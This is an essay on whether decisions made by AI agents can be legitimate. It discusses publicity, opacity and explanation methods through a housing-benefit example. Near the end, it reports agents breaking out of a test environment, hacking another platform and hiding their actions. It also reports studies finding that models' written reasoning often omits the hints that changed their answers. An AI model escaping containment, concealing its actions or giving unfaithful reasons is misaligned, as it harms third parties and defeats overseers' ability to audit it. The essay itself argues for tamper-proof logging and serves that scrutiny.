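# Whether decisions made by AI agents can be legitimate to the people they affect

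## What legitimacy means and when an AI agent exercises power

Power over free and equal people is politically legitimate when someone holds and uses it rightfully. Philosophers developed this idea mostly for the state, which taxes and punishes people whether or not they agree, but the question of legitimacy also arises for smaller powers, such as the power to stop a housing payment or turn down a tenant. Governments and firms are beginning to hand such decisions to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and take actions themselves, such as querying a database or sending a letter. On many accounts, power over people is rightful only if they can know how its holder uses it and could agree to it. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet, because their workings are hard to follow and they can act without any official taking part in the decision.

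### Power and the right to use it

Writers on automated decisions define power broadly. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines it as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. No threat of force is necessary. A bank that refuses a loan has power in this sense, and so does a social media company that decides which posts people see.

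Lazar argues that power over others needs justification even when it is used well, and he bases this on three values he regards as democratic. Someone under another's power is always at risk of wrongful interference, so her liberty is less secure. The two also no longer relate as equals. And when one party has power over many people, those people are not deciding together the terms on which they live. Lazar thinks a good enough end can outweigh these objections, but something morally objectionable then remains, and people in power should first try to resolve the objections.

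A decision can be correct even when the person who made it had no right to make it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a skilled investor whose friend spends on impulse and likes risky bets. The investor would manage the friend's money carefully and better than the friend does, but that doesn't give the investor the right to take it over. Or suppose a retired caseworker, whose old password still works, looks up a neighbour's benefit file, sees that he no longer qualifies and stops his payment. The benefits office would have reached the same result, but she no longer had the authority to make that decision.

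She lacked authority, the right to exercise a particular power. Justice is a separate matter and concerns what people are owed, including a fair share of benefits and burdens. A council that has the right to set the rules on housing support can still set unjust ones. An illegitimate regime can also enforce a just law. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough to let the regime enforce that law, but the regime remained illegitimate while it did so.

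### Who, how and for what ends

Lazar sorts the demands on power into three questions, which Stone and Mittelstadt take over from him.

Who holds the power, and what gives that person or body the right to it? Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of bail, asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide the conditions.

Lazar also considers how the holder uses power. He asks for limits on its range and degree, and for clear rules that people know in advance and that officials apply consistently to similar cases. Someone who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves. There must also be a working way to challenge decisions and to replace those who decide badly.

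Legitimacy depends partly on the *ends* for which the holder uses power. A benefits office may acceptably aim to pay the right people the right amount, but not to save money by wearing claimants down.

A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Lazar (2024), *Governing the Algorithmic City*, finds the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often reasonable and its procedures often impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because it owes its position to a unilateral decision by the company. By contrast, Stone and Mittelstadt count Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson among the theorists for whom power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative improves on. On that view, the objection to the retired caseworker would have to be about the results of letting people like her act, and a sufficiently reliable machine's record alone might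 be enough to give it the right to decide.

Writers use "legitimacy" differently, which can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the *how* question and "authority" for the *who* question, while Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the *who* question. Lazar concedes in a note to his lecture that most political philosophers use the word as they do, but he prefers his own usage because "legitimacy" literally means constraint by rules. From here on, "legitimacy" covers both the rightful holding of power and its rightful use, and "authority" is the part that answers the *who* question.

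| Question | Lazar | Stone and Mittelstadt | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power, and by what right? | proper authority | legitimacy | authority, a part of legitimacy |
| How does the holder use it? | procedural legitimacy | constraints on the exercise of power | the other part of legitimacy |
| For what ends? | substantive justification | constraints on its objectives | justified ends, which include justice |

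For public bodies, the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a grant of power can carry conditions on its use, and that a decision-maker who breaks them exceeds the grant and so acts illegitimately in their sense too. If the law lets a council stop payments only after a hearing, a council that stops them without one acts illegitimately by either definition.

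### What people believe about power

These questions leave out what people think of the power over them, which the sociologist Max Weber did ask about. In a passage that Stone and Mittelstadt quote, he wrote that "the basis of every system of authority" is a belief that lends prestige to the people in charge. Many social scientists have followed him and treat an institution as legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. That belief is perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments can measure. It describes the public's attitude, whereas someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice itself, so a poll that found wide approval would not refute her.

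An organisation's public approval can differ from its moral standing for years. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap to be especially wide for automated decision systems, meaning any computer systems that make, or supply the basis for, decisions about people. They argue that people grow reluctant to question an institution they deal with every day, that computers seem objective, and that trade secrecy hides the evidence. They don't estimate how far people are likely to misjudge these systems, but their reasons are enough to show that approval ratings are not a reliable measure of legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy still matters because organisations depend on public support to keep such systems running, and losing it can force them to change or abandon a system.

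### What an agent does that a scoring program does not

A scoring program takes in data about a person and returns a number. COMPAS, for example, is a commercial program that gives judges in the United States a risk assessment to inform pre-trial detention decisions. Lazar observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS can influence decisions across dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. The score may sway a judge considerably, but the judge still has to decide before anyone is kept in jail.

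With an agent, that last human step can disappear. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) contrasts earlier generative tools, which mainly respond to prompts, with systems that plan the steps towards a goal and use other tools and systems to reach it. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. India's Kisan e-Mitra belongs with the earlier tools. This government chatbot handles more than 8,000 queries a day from farmers about agricultural schemes, according to Kannan K in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*. An agent could also verify a farmer's documents or process a grievance.

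Ordinarily, the people who design or deploy an AI agent exercise power through it. But Lazar argues that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people's prospects, options and attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers cannot foresee and control beforehand. His example is a language model that a company trains against a list of written principles. The principles overlap and conflict, and nobody has ranked them, so the model does much of the interpreting, and in doing so decides what its users can get it to do. On Lazar's account, the company and the model both exercise power at once, but he does not infer that the model is morally responsible for anything.

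This test is a matter of degree. An agent that stops a payment whenever recorded savings pass a fixed limit adds nothing to the rule that officials wrote. An agent told to find claimants who no longer qualify may have to decide whether monthly transfers from a claimant's sister are income or a loan, even though nobody gave it a rule for this. Its owners might predict fairly well how many payments it will stop without knowing which claimants will lose them.

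### A housing-benefit agent and a landlord's agent

A city might use an AI agent to review housing benefit. The agent would read a claimant's file, check her bank's and employer's records, decide that she is ineligible, write the decision letter and stop the payment, all without an official seeing the case.

The city is the *deployer*, the public body or firm that puts an agent to work on its behalf. The software company that built the agent is the *developer*. A *human operator* is a person who can approve, change or stop the decision before it takes effect, and this case has none. The *affected people* are all those whose prospects, options or rights the decision changes, whether or not they deal with the city. Here they include the claimant, her children, and the landlord who does not get his rent. Timcke (2025) notes that a deployer may use a model in a way its developer never intended,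 and may not fully understand how the model works. It is then hard to say who is responsible for a bad decision.

The agent may well be correct that the claimant earned too much, but that doesn't settle whether the city had the right to let an agent decide, or whether it used its power over her rightfully.

The case is invented. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a similar one in *Beware of Government by AI*, in which a single mother's childcare benefits stop after an agent flags her bank activity, and her appeal sends her from one automated system to another. They call such scenes documented patterns, but their evidence, from the Netherlands, Australia and two American states, concerns older automated systems. It shows how automated benefit decisions can go wrong, but it isn't direct evidence about agents.

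A private example is a landlord's agent that reads rental applications, checks credit records and references, rejects some applicants and offers the flat to someone else. One landlord with one flat has little power over an applicant who can look elsewhere. If most landlords in the city use the same company's agent, looking elsewhere does not help her, because the same developer's choices affect most of her applications. Lazar holds that the *who* and *how* questions become more demanding as the stakes rise and as power becomes a way of governing people, which means setting and enforcing the norms of an institution. The landlord's agent can therefore go from needing little justification to needing a great deal as more landlords adopt it, even if its code stays the same.

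Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation creates a new relation, which needs its own justification, whenever it changes either the parties or the power, for instance when an outside developer ends up making policy choices. They agree that a power which is already legitimate needs no second grant. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom they are answering, sees no new demand for justification because AI enters systems that were already coercive. Either deployer could also reply that nothing new has happened, since the city could always stop benefits and landlords could always choose their tenants. Stone and Mittelstadt have the stronger argument about the housing agent, because even if coercion is no greater than before, a company that nobody put in charge of housing policy may now be influencing who keeps a home.

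### How far governments let agents act

Official positions on AI agents differed widely in 2026. On 23 April, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of all federal sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years (Khaleej Times, *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*, 2026). He said AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The target was still in place in late November, when 17 partners joined the effort (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*).

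It is less clear how many cases agents are meant to decide alone. A finance-company executive in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought the 50% target achievable if it counts services in which AI only assists, particularly simple, high-volume ones. An official in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables".

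Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July that AI would not replace the people who process benefit claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Three months later, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Will reports that Rojas was speaking of AI tasks in general, not benefit cases, and that he wanted agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. These are plans and policy statements, not evidence that an agent already closes cases like the claimant's. But Rojas's reason suggests that a staff shortage might remove the human operator without anyone arguing that agents have a right to decide.

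Under many accounts of legitimacy, the city and the landlord would have to meet two conditions. The knowledge condition, which philosophers call publicity, is that people must be able to find out that someone is using power over them, who it is, and why. The assent condition is that people must actually consent to that power, or at least that they could reasonably accept it.

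## Whether affected people must be able to know how they are governed

Transparency gives citizens access to information about what government does, which mainly helps them as voters and campaigners. Publicity, the knowledge condition, is about access to reasons, and it matters to citizens when the law is applied to them. A city could be transparent by publishing its housing-benefit agent's source code, its contract with the developer and all the agent's error statistics, and a claimant could still read everything without finding out why her payment stopped.

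To meet the publicity requirement, a decision must rest on a reason that connects the applicable rule to the facts of the case, and the people affected must be able to obtain and understand that reason. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes this test from Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari and applies it to public authorities and to private bodies with public-facing power. An agent fails the first part if it stops a claimant's payment because her file resembles the files of people who turned out to be ineligible, since that resemblance doesn't connect any rule to what she earned. It fails the second part if it applies the income limit correctly but tells her only that her "circumstances have changed", which leaves her without access to the reason.

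*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls opacity "a legitimacy defect", but this follows almost immediately from the paper's definition, which makes legitimacy depend on whether people can recognise power over them as rightfully exercised. Someone who thinks good results make power legitimate would reject that definition, so the claim that people must be able to know how they are governed needs an independent argument.

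### Kant, Rawls and being able to see equal treatment

Immanuel Kant proposed a test in 1795, in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not openly declare the principle behind it. If a plan works only while its victims don't know about it, they presumably have good reason to resist it. Kant admitted that passing the test proves little, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and still carry it out. The test is also hypothetical, so a city that never tells claimants anything could pass, as long as its policy would still work if announced.

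John Rawls thought people should actually know the principles that govern them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choosing principles for their society must choose them on the understanding that everyone will know them. *Political Liberalism* (1993) adds that the full justification of those principles should be available to citizens. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic principles, and a claimant can know the principles of housing policy without knowing why an agent decided against her.

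Thomas Christiano came closer to her problem in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argued that people need to be treated as equals and to be able to see that they are, because everyone is fallible and tends to misjudge other people's interests. He mainly had legislatures in mind, but whoever decides whether a sister's monthly transfers count as income is filling a gap that the legislature left, so the same requirement of publicity seems to apply to that decision too.

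### Lazar's argument from power to explanation

The most detailed argument for applying publicity to decision systems is in Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), a draft of his paper on democratic duties of explanation. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Computational systems, especially AI, create new power over people and intensify existing power.
2. Unless the end is overwhelmingly important, this power is permissible only if its holders have authority and follow proper procedures.
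3. Authority and proper procedure both depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise the power must be able to determine that its holders meet these standards.
4. People can determine this only if the holders can explain how they reach decisions, including what their systems contribute.
5. So anyone who exercises power through an opaque system must be able to explain it to the political community.

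Step 3 is the most contentious. Lazar asks the reader to imagine a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens have no way to tell whether it has authority or follows its own rules. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state falls short of both standards. A defender of good results need not agree, so he gives further arguments.

One argument concerns equality. Limits on officials restore some equality between them and the public, because the public sets the limits. But social relations consist partly in how people understand them, and Lazar concludes that people are not being treated as equals if they cannot tell whether they are. This seems too strong. If a firm paid men and women the same but kept its payroll secret, its staff would have equal pay without any assurance of it. Lacking that assurance is a real loss, which may be enough to support the argument.

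Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. Consent is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can't sensibly withdraw it if they never learn what happened next. Consent often has to be visible to third parties as well. A neighbour who sees someone driving off in an absent owner's car has reason to stop him, even if the owner lent it to him, unless he can show proof such as the keys.

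Lazar's main example is a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one directly and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a resident to pick up litter she didn't drop. Genuine authority would give the resident some reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But none of the constables can prove they were appointed. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give them authority and failed.

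The example is persuasive about who holds power, but less so about how they use it. Suppose the computer had kept a sealed list that a court clerk could check on request. The constables could then prove their authority, even if most residents never saw the list, but the resident still wouldn't know why the constable had singled her out. Similarly, a public register could show that the city had authorised its housing agent without explaining the decision about the claimant's payment.

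To defend access to reasons, Lazar relies more on the value of a community governing itself. He imagines someone who bases every decision on an astrologer's pronouncements and, by luck, does well. Someone who makes the same choices but understands why they are right seems more self-determining. By analogy, a community that makes decisions through models nobody understands governs itself less fully. Lazar claims only that relying on opaque processes by choice leaves people less in control, not that they must understand everything about their government.

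A critic might accept all this and still object to step 4, arguing that a justification is enough. The city could show that the claimant earned too much without explaining how the agent decided. Lazar replies that this answers only the question about ends. It doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules or whether anyone had authorised it to apply them. And people may need an explanation most when no justification exists. He cites Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it had relied on averaged income, which Lazar thinks it should not have done.

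### The political community or the person affected

Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations partly to the people whose freedom a decision restricts, but primarily to the political community. Power used without authority wrongs everyone with a right to decide who governs, even if the person it is used on got the correct result. So the city must be able to give an explanation when asked, but it need not send one with every decision. Depending on the stakes and on what is feasible, it can often explain the system as a whole.

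Lazar's standard is that any reasonably competent member of the community should be able to determine whether the power is legitimate and authorised. The city doesn't have to tailor its explanation to each reader, because he thinks citizenship requires some effort. But a technical report that only machine-learning engineers can follow would not be enough.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on each person's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which involves understanding an institution's rules well enough to pursue their own ends within it and to object when it goes wrong. If the claimant knows that the agent counted her sister's transfers as income, she can reply that they were loans. Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) likewise gives the right of scrutiny to the people subject to algorithmic decisions, since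 they cannot be expected to abide by standards they might reasonably refuse to endorse.

Lazar regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his own, and each covers cases that the other can miss. A full briefing to a council committee might satisfy the political community's claim while the claimant still knows nothing about her case. But the city could also send 10,000 people accurate letters, and none of them could tell that the agent stops payments to single mothers twice as often as to anyone else. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns against relying too heavily on tools meant to empower individuals. She argues that both transparency and counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the outcome, create problematic relationships of dependence. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power.

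People outside the political community pose a further difficulty. Lazar lists visa decisions among those that call for explanation, but a foreign applicant has not authorised the ministry that refuses her. On his account, she has a claim to an explanation because the decision restricts her freedom, though the ministry's main duty is to its own public. An argument based on her interest in defending herself applies to her more directly.

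The case for publicity is weaker for the landlord's agent than for the city's. Lazar says that some demands of authority apply to a company that merely does business with the public's permission, but that the procedural standards may not. A rejected applicant still has an interest in knowing the reason when the decision-maker is private, but one refusal may not matter enough to give her a right to be told, unless the same agent screens applicants for most of the city's flats.

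### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher had already argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that incomprehensible systems endanger legitimacy. By "algocracy" he means government organised around algorithms that structure and constrain how people interact with officials, information and each other. His argument is about the worry that people cannot understand the basis for these systems' decisions, which he distinguishes from the privacy worry that the systems collect data covertly.

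He adapts it from David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at identifying those outcomes, there seems to be a case for putting them in charge. Estlund objects that procedures must be justifiable to people in terms they can understand, which expert judgement may not be. Danaher argues that the objection is at least as strong against algorithms:

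1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's opportunities to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimate decision-making.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that all opaque systems are illegitimate. Danaher thinks outcomes and procedures both count towards legitimacy, so he has to weigh the loss of understanding against possible gains in accuracy and fairness. He also thinks the loss can be gradual. In some of Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm assigns goods to wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. He fears governments will likewise start with systems that are easy to understand and come to depend on ones nobody can understand.

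The first premise doesn't specify how much people must understand. Danaher says that treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors a system uses, so it isn't enough for everyone to know that a tax agency's algorithm picks out likely evaders. They don't need to know every detail, but he doesn't say exactly how much they do need to know.

The premise also combines comprehension with participation, though a system could provide one without the other. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) values the friction created when officials argue, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose. Even if an agent gave perfect reasons for everything it did, the city would still lose that friction. Meeting the publicity requirement would therefore answer only part of Danaher's argument.

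Danaher supports the second premise by pointing to secrecy laws, machine learning and the way programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones. Timcke thinks the problem is particularly serious for agents, whose reasoning even their developers may struggle to follow. Danaher doubts that programmers always understand the system. Even if they do, and are the ones really in charge, he argues that rule by programmers is just another form of rule by experts.

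### Whether a machine can breach a duty to the public

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher's account is too simple. In his view, opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For example, a minister who conceals her reasons may prevent people from holding her to account when she owes them that opportunity. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the standards used for human governments don't apply to them with quite the same force. He doesn't claim that algocracy is legitimate, but he says its critics need new grounds for their objection.

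One answer is that the deployer has the obligations. Stone and Mittelstadt apply the requirements of legitimacy to whoever designs, deploys or uses a system. If the city owes the claimant a reason, it still owes her one after giving her case to an AI agent that has no duties. Similarly, a landlord who uses a guard dog to keep a tenant out of her flat has wronged the tenant, even though the dog has no obligations to her.

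If the city owes people reasons, it shouldn't use an agent that cannot supply them for decisions of this kind. It cannot excuse itself by saying that explaining the agent's decision is impossible, because it could have chosen not to deploy the agent. Outsourcing makes it harder to give reasons. *The contractual vacuum* observes that administrative law assumes the decision-maker has the records and reasons a court needs to review the decision. When an authority buys AI from a supplier, it keeps formal responsibility, but much of that material may be outside its control. The city therefore has to secure access to it before signing the contract.

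The deployer answer works less well when the agent settles a question that nobody considered. If the agent treats the sister's transfers as income without being instructed to, the city had no reason of its own at the time. Officials could review the case and supply a reason afterwards, which might justify stopping the payment but would not explain why the agent stopped it. The answer fails altogether if an algorithm governs and no person or institution remains in charge of it. Volkov's paper begins with a system close to this, in which an algorithm oversees government. His argument is strongest for that kind of system, which is very different from the city's housing agent.

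Lazar's argument may avoid the problem entirely. The litter constables act in good faith and breach no duty, yet they lack authority because nobody can verify their appointment. If authority consists partly in publicity, opacity can undermine it whether or not the decision-maker has obligations. Volkov could respond that the town breached a duty by keeping no record. Even then, the fault would lie with the body that set up the system, as it does with the city under the deployer answer.

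### Human officials are opaque too

People often don't know why they made a decision, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demands for algorithmic transparency involve a double standard. If publicity required access to the real causes of every decision, few human governments would be legitimate.

Lazar rejects such a bleak view of human reasoning, but his more useful reply is that publicity does not require knowing an official's private motives. A benefits officer can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what her rationale was, whether she treated similar cases alike and who authorised her.

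Juries are a harder case, because jurors in English and American criminal trials normally give no reasons for their verdicts. The public can know how the court selected the jurors, what evidence it admitted and how the judge explained the law, but not why the jurors believed one witness over another. If jury verdicts are legitimate, then a decision can sometimes be legitimate without people having access to the reasons for it. Perhaps an open trial, a panel of fellow citizens and the possibility of appeal make up for the missing reasons. A housing agent has no such safeguards unless the city provides them, so the comparison with juries doesn't justify its failure to give reasons.

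Lazar's reply also limits what critics can demand of AI. If the officer doesn't have to explain what went on in her brain, the city shouldn't have to interpret every number inside its agent. A reliable record of the rule the agent applied, the evidence it used and how it treated similar cases might be enough. Lazar says such explanations are already technically possible, but he was writing in 2022 about computational systems in general. His claim may not hold for an agent that chooses its own steps and searches several databases.

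### Justified secrets and the SyRI judgment

Some secrecy has a good purpose. For example, a tax office that announced exactly which patterns trigger an audit would help evaders avoid audits. Lazar accepts that other considerations can sometimes override publicity, but he thinks the danger of disclosure comes mainly from explaining a system to the people it judges. The authority can explain it to the public's representatives instead. In his example, an army would not explain its AI-assisted decisions to its enemies, but it should explain them, in a secure setting, to the representatives of the people it protects.

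The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) is a good test of this proposal. It linked personal data held by different public bodies and flagged people whom officials might investigate for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. SyRI was an automated decision system rather than an agent, and its risk reports did not themselves stop anyone's benefits. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

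On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. *The contractual vacuum* summarizes the court as finding the interference insufficiently transparent and foreseeable. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy.

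The court based its reasoning partly on people's inability to know about the profiling. The law did not require the authorities to tell people individually that SyRI was processing their data or had produced a risk report on them. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report about them. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a report in these circumstances. It did not hold that the lack of individual notice alone made the system unlawful, but considered it together with the secrecy of the risk model and the lack of a prior independent review of each project.

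The judges couldn't examine the system properly either, because the state did not give them enough verifiable information to establish what kind of technology SyRI used. So, at least as far as the court was concerned, SyRI did not meet even the more limited standard of publicity that Lazar allows for secret systems.

If the state had shown everything to the judges and a closed parliamentary committee, that might have satisfied Lazar, but a woman wrongly flagged because of an old address still wouldn't have known there was anything to correct. The risk that people will game the system is a reason to hide the exact indicators, and an active investigation is a reason to delay telling her about the report, but neither seems to justify never telling her. Vredenburgh's individual right is therefore needed even when the public's representatives know how a system works.

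The rejected flat-hunter may be in a similar position to the people in SyRI's register. An applicant who never hears back may not know that an agent rejected her, or even that anyone made a decision, whereas the benefit claimant can at least see that her payment has stopped.

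## Which kinds of opacity matter, and which explanations remove them

Opacity is whatever keeps people from understanding how a decision came about. A rental applicant faces it when she never learns that an agent rejected her, and so does a claimant who has the agent's source code but can't read it. The landlord could solve the applicant's problem with one sentence in an email saying that an agent made the decision. The claimant would need someone to interpret the code, and there may be parts of the agent that nobody can interpret.

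### Secret, technical, inscrutable or strange

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine-learning models. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) extend her list to four by separating models people can't follow from models they can follow but can't make sense of.

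Secrecy can hide that a decision system exists, or only how it works. Both problems also occur without computers. Selbst and Barocas trace the demand that no personal-data system exist in secret to a 1973 US government report. Law can remove this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure, although firms will claim trade secrecy and officials will say that disclosure would let people game the system.

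Disclosure helps readers little if they lack specialised knowledge. Teaching them could help in principle, but a claimant can't be expected to learn programming in the time she has. A trained adviser could read the code for her, though Selbst and Barocas warn that some training in programming may not be enough.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that even experts with full access can't follow them. The test that Selbst and Barocas use is whether a person could work out in her head what the model would do with a given input. Four mathematical properties make this easier:

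- **Linearity:** each extra euro of income changes the result by the same amount.
- **Monotonicity:** more income always pushes the result in the same direction.
- **Continuity:** a small change in income never makes the result jump.
- **Low dimensionality:** the model uses few variables, so there are fewer interactions to keep in mind.

A single published income limit is easy to understand even though it breaks continuity, but thousands of such jumps across hundreds of variables are not. Research can reduce inscrutability by producing simpler models or better approximations of complex ones, and the law could require a city to use a simple model wherever one is adequate.

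Selbst and Barocas call a model nonintuitive when people can see which relationship it relies on but cannot make sense of why that relationship holds. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit someone eats at breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to her. Suppose the housing agent used a risk score that rises when a claimant changes her phone number in spring. The claimant could fully understand this and still not know whether it was a sound or fair reason to suspect her.

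Further disclosure doesn't help here. Researchers might find the cause, but Selbst and Barocas point out that the real causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. Lawmakers could restrict models to variables with an obvious bearing on the outcome, but this would exclude the unexpected patterns that make machine learning valuable. Selbst and Barocas propose documenting how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For benefit decisions, restricting the variables seems right, at least at the final step. Housing law has a rule about income but none about phone numbers, so the score could at most prompt someone to check her income.

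Ed Felten was more optimistic in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*. He separated four similar complaints and thought all of them could be addressed in the long run. That is plausible for secrecy. For nonintuitive models, it is true only if people stop relying on the strange patterns the models find or accept some justification other than an explanation of how the model works.

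### What agents add

These distinctions come from work on single models, but the housing agent might take 40 steps. It opens the claimant's file, requests her bank records, finds a monthly transfer from her sister, looks up the income rule, has a second agent classify the transfer, adds up the total and stops the payment. A reader could understand each step and still not know why the agent requested three months of bank records when twelve would have shown that she was repaying her sister.

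The agent's tools can also make its decision impossible to reproduce if no one saved their replies, because the bank's database may return different figures next week. An agent that keeps notes from earlier cases may treat family transfers differently in June than it did in March, even though no one has changed its code. If the second agent belongs to another company, the city's records might contain only its one-word answer, "income".

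Most of this opacity comes from missing records, which the city can fix by having the software save every query, reply, note and model version. The steps that call for judgement, such as the second agent's choice of that one word, would still be inscrutable.

### Counterfactuals

Suppose the income limit is 1,900 euros a month. The claimant earns 1,700 and receives 400 from her sister, so the agent counts 2,100. To produce a counterfactual, which tells her what would have changed the outcome, the city's software:

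1. takes her file and the refusal as fixed;
2. changes one or more entries and runs the decision again;
3. looks for the smallest change, among things she could alter, that makes her eligible;
4. reports that change to her.

The claimant then reads, "With 200 euros less income you would have qualified." This explanation is accurate and easy to produce, and a supplier can keep its trade secrets because nobody has to examine the model's inner workings. But it doesn't mention her sister's transfers, so she might reasonably conclude that she should work fewer hours. The explanation "If your sister's transfers had been loans, you would have qualified" is equally true and gives her something to dispute.

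*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that a person might ask whether an automated decision treated her fairly and what she could do differently next time. A counterfactual mainly answers the second question.

Counterfactual explanations are also less dependable for agents than for single models. When the city changes an entry and runs the agent again, the agent may query other databases or classify the transfers differently. The city would need many runs to find out whether 200 euros had made the difference.

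### Feature attribution by a surrogate model

Feature attribution gives each input a share in the result. One popular technique, LIME, gets these shares from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a particular case. For the claimant, the software would make thousands of slightly altered copies of her data, run each through the original model and record the results. It would then fit a simple formula to them, counting the copies most like her real file most heavily:

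score ≈ *a* + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × transfers + *b*₃ × recent change of address

The fitted numbers *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the explanation. A related technique, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time and averages how much the score changes when each is added, across every possible order.

The formula describes the surrogate, which Pamuk stresses is not guaranteed to match the original closely. Its builders decide which parts of the original to represent closely, so they can clarify some and hide others. Even a good surrogate deals only with inscrutability. If a recent change of address carries a large weight, the claimant learns that it mattered but not why it should.

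Both techniques also need a list of inputs to vary. An agent that reads letters and chooses its own databases has no such list, so attribution would work better on a risk-scoring tool that the agent calls than on the decision as a whole.

### The log of actions

A log records what the agent did and when. The relevant part of the claimant's might contain five entries:

- 09:14: requested bank records, January to March
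- 09:14: received records, including three transfers of €400 from one sender
- 09:15: second agent classified transfers as income
- 09:16: monthly income €2,100, limit €1,900
- 09:17: sent letter and stopped payment

With this she can see what the counterfactual left out and reply that she has been repaying her sister. But the log doesn't show why the second agent chose "income".

Investigators met the same limit after a far more serious incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a secure environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside inquiry, wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing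 scrutiny over agents' safety* adds that the agents tried to hide what they had done. A city should therefore have separate software write the log and store it where the agent can't alter it.

### Reasons in the agent's own words

The easiest way to find out why an agent did something is to ask it, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. An agent can give every claimant fluent reasons. Those reasons are faithful if they report what caused the decision.

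Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B or a supposedly leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

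Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before.

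A second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), bears more directly on the letter a claimant receives. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, Young compared the model's reasoning with the answer it then gave the user by searching both for words connected with the hint.

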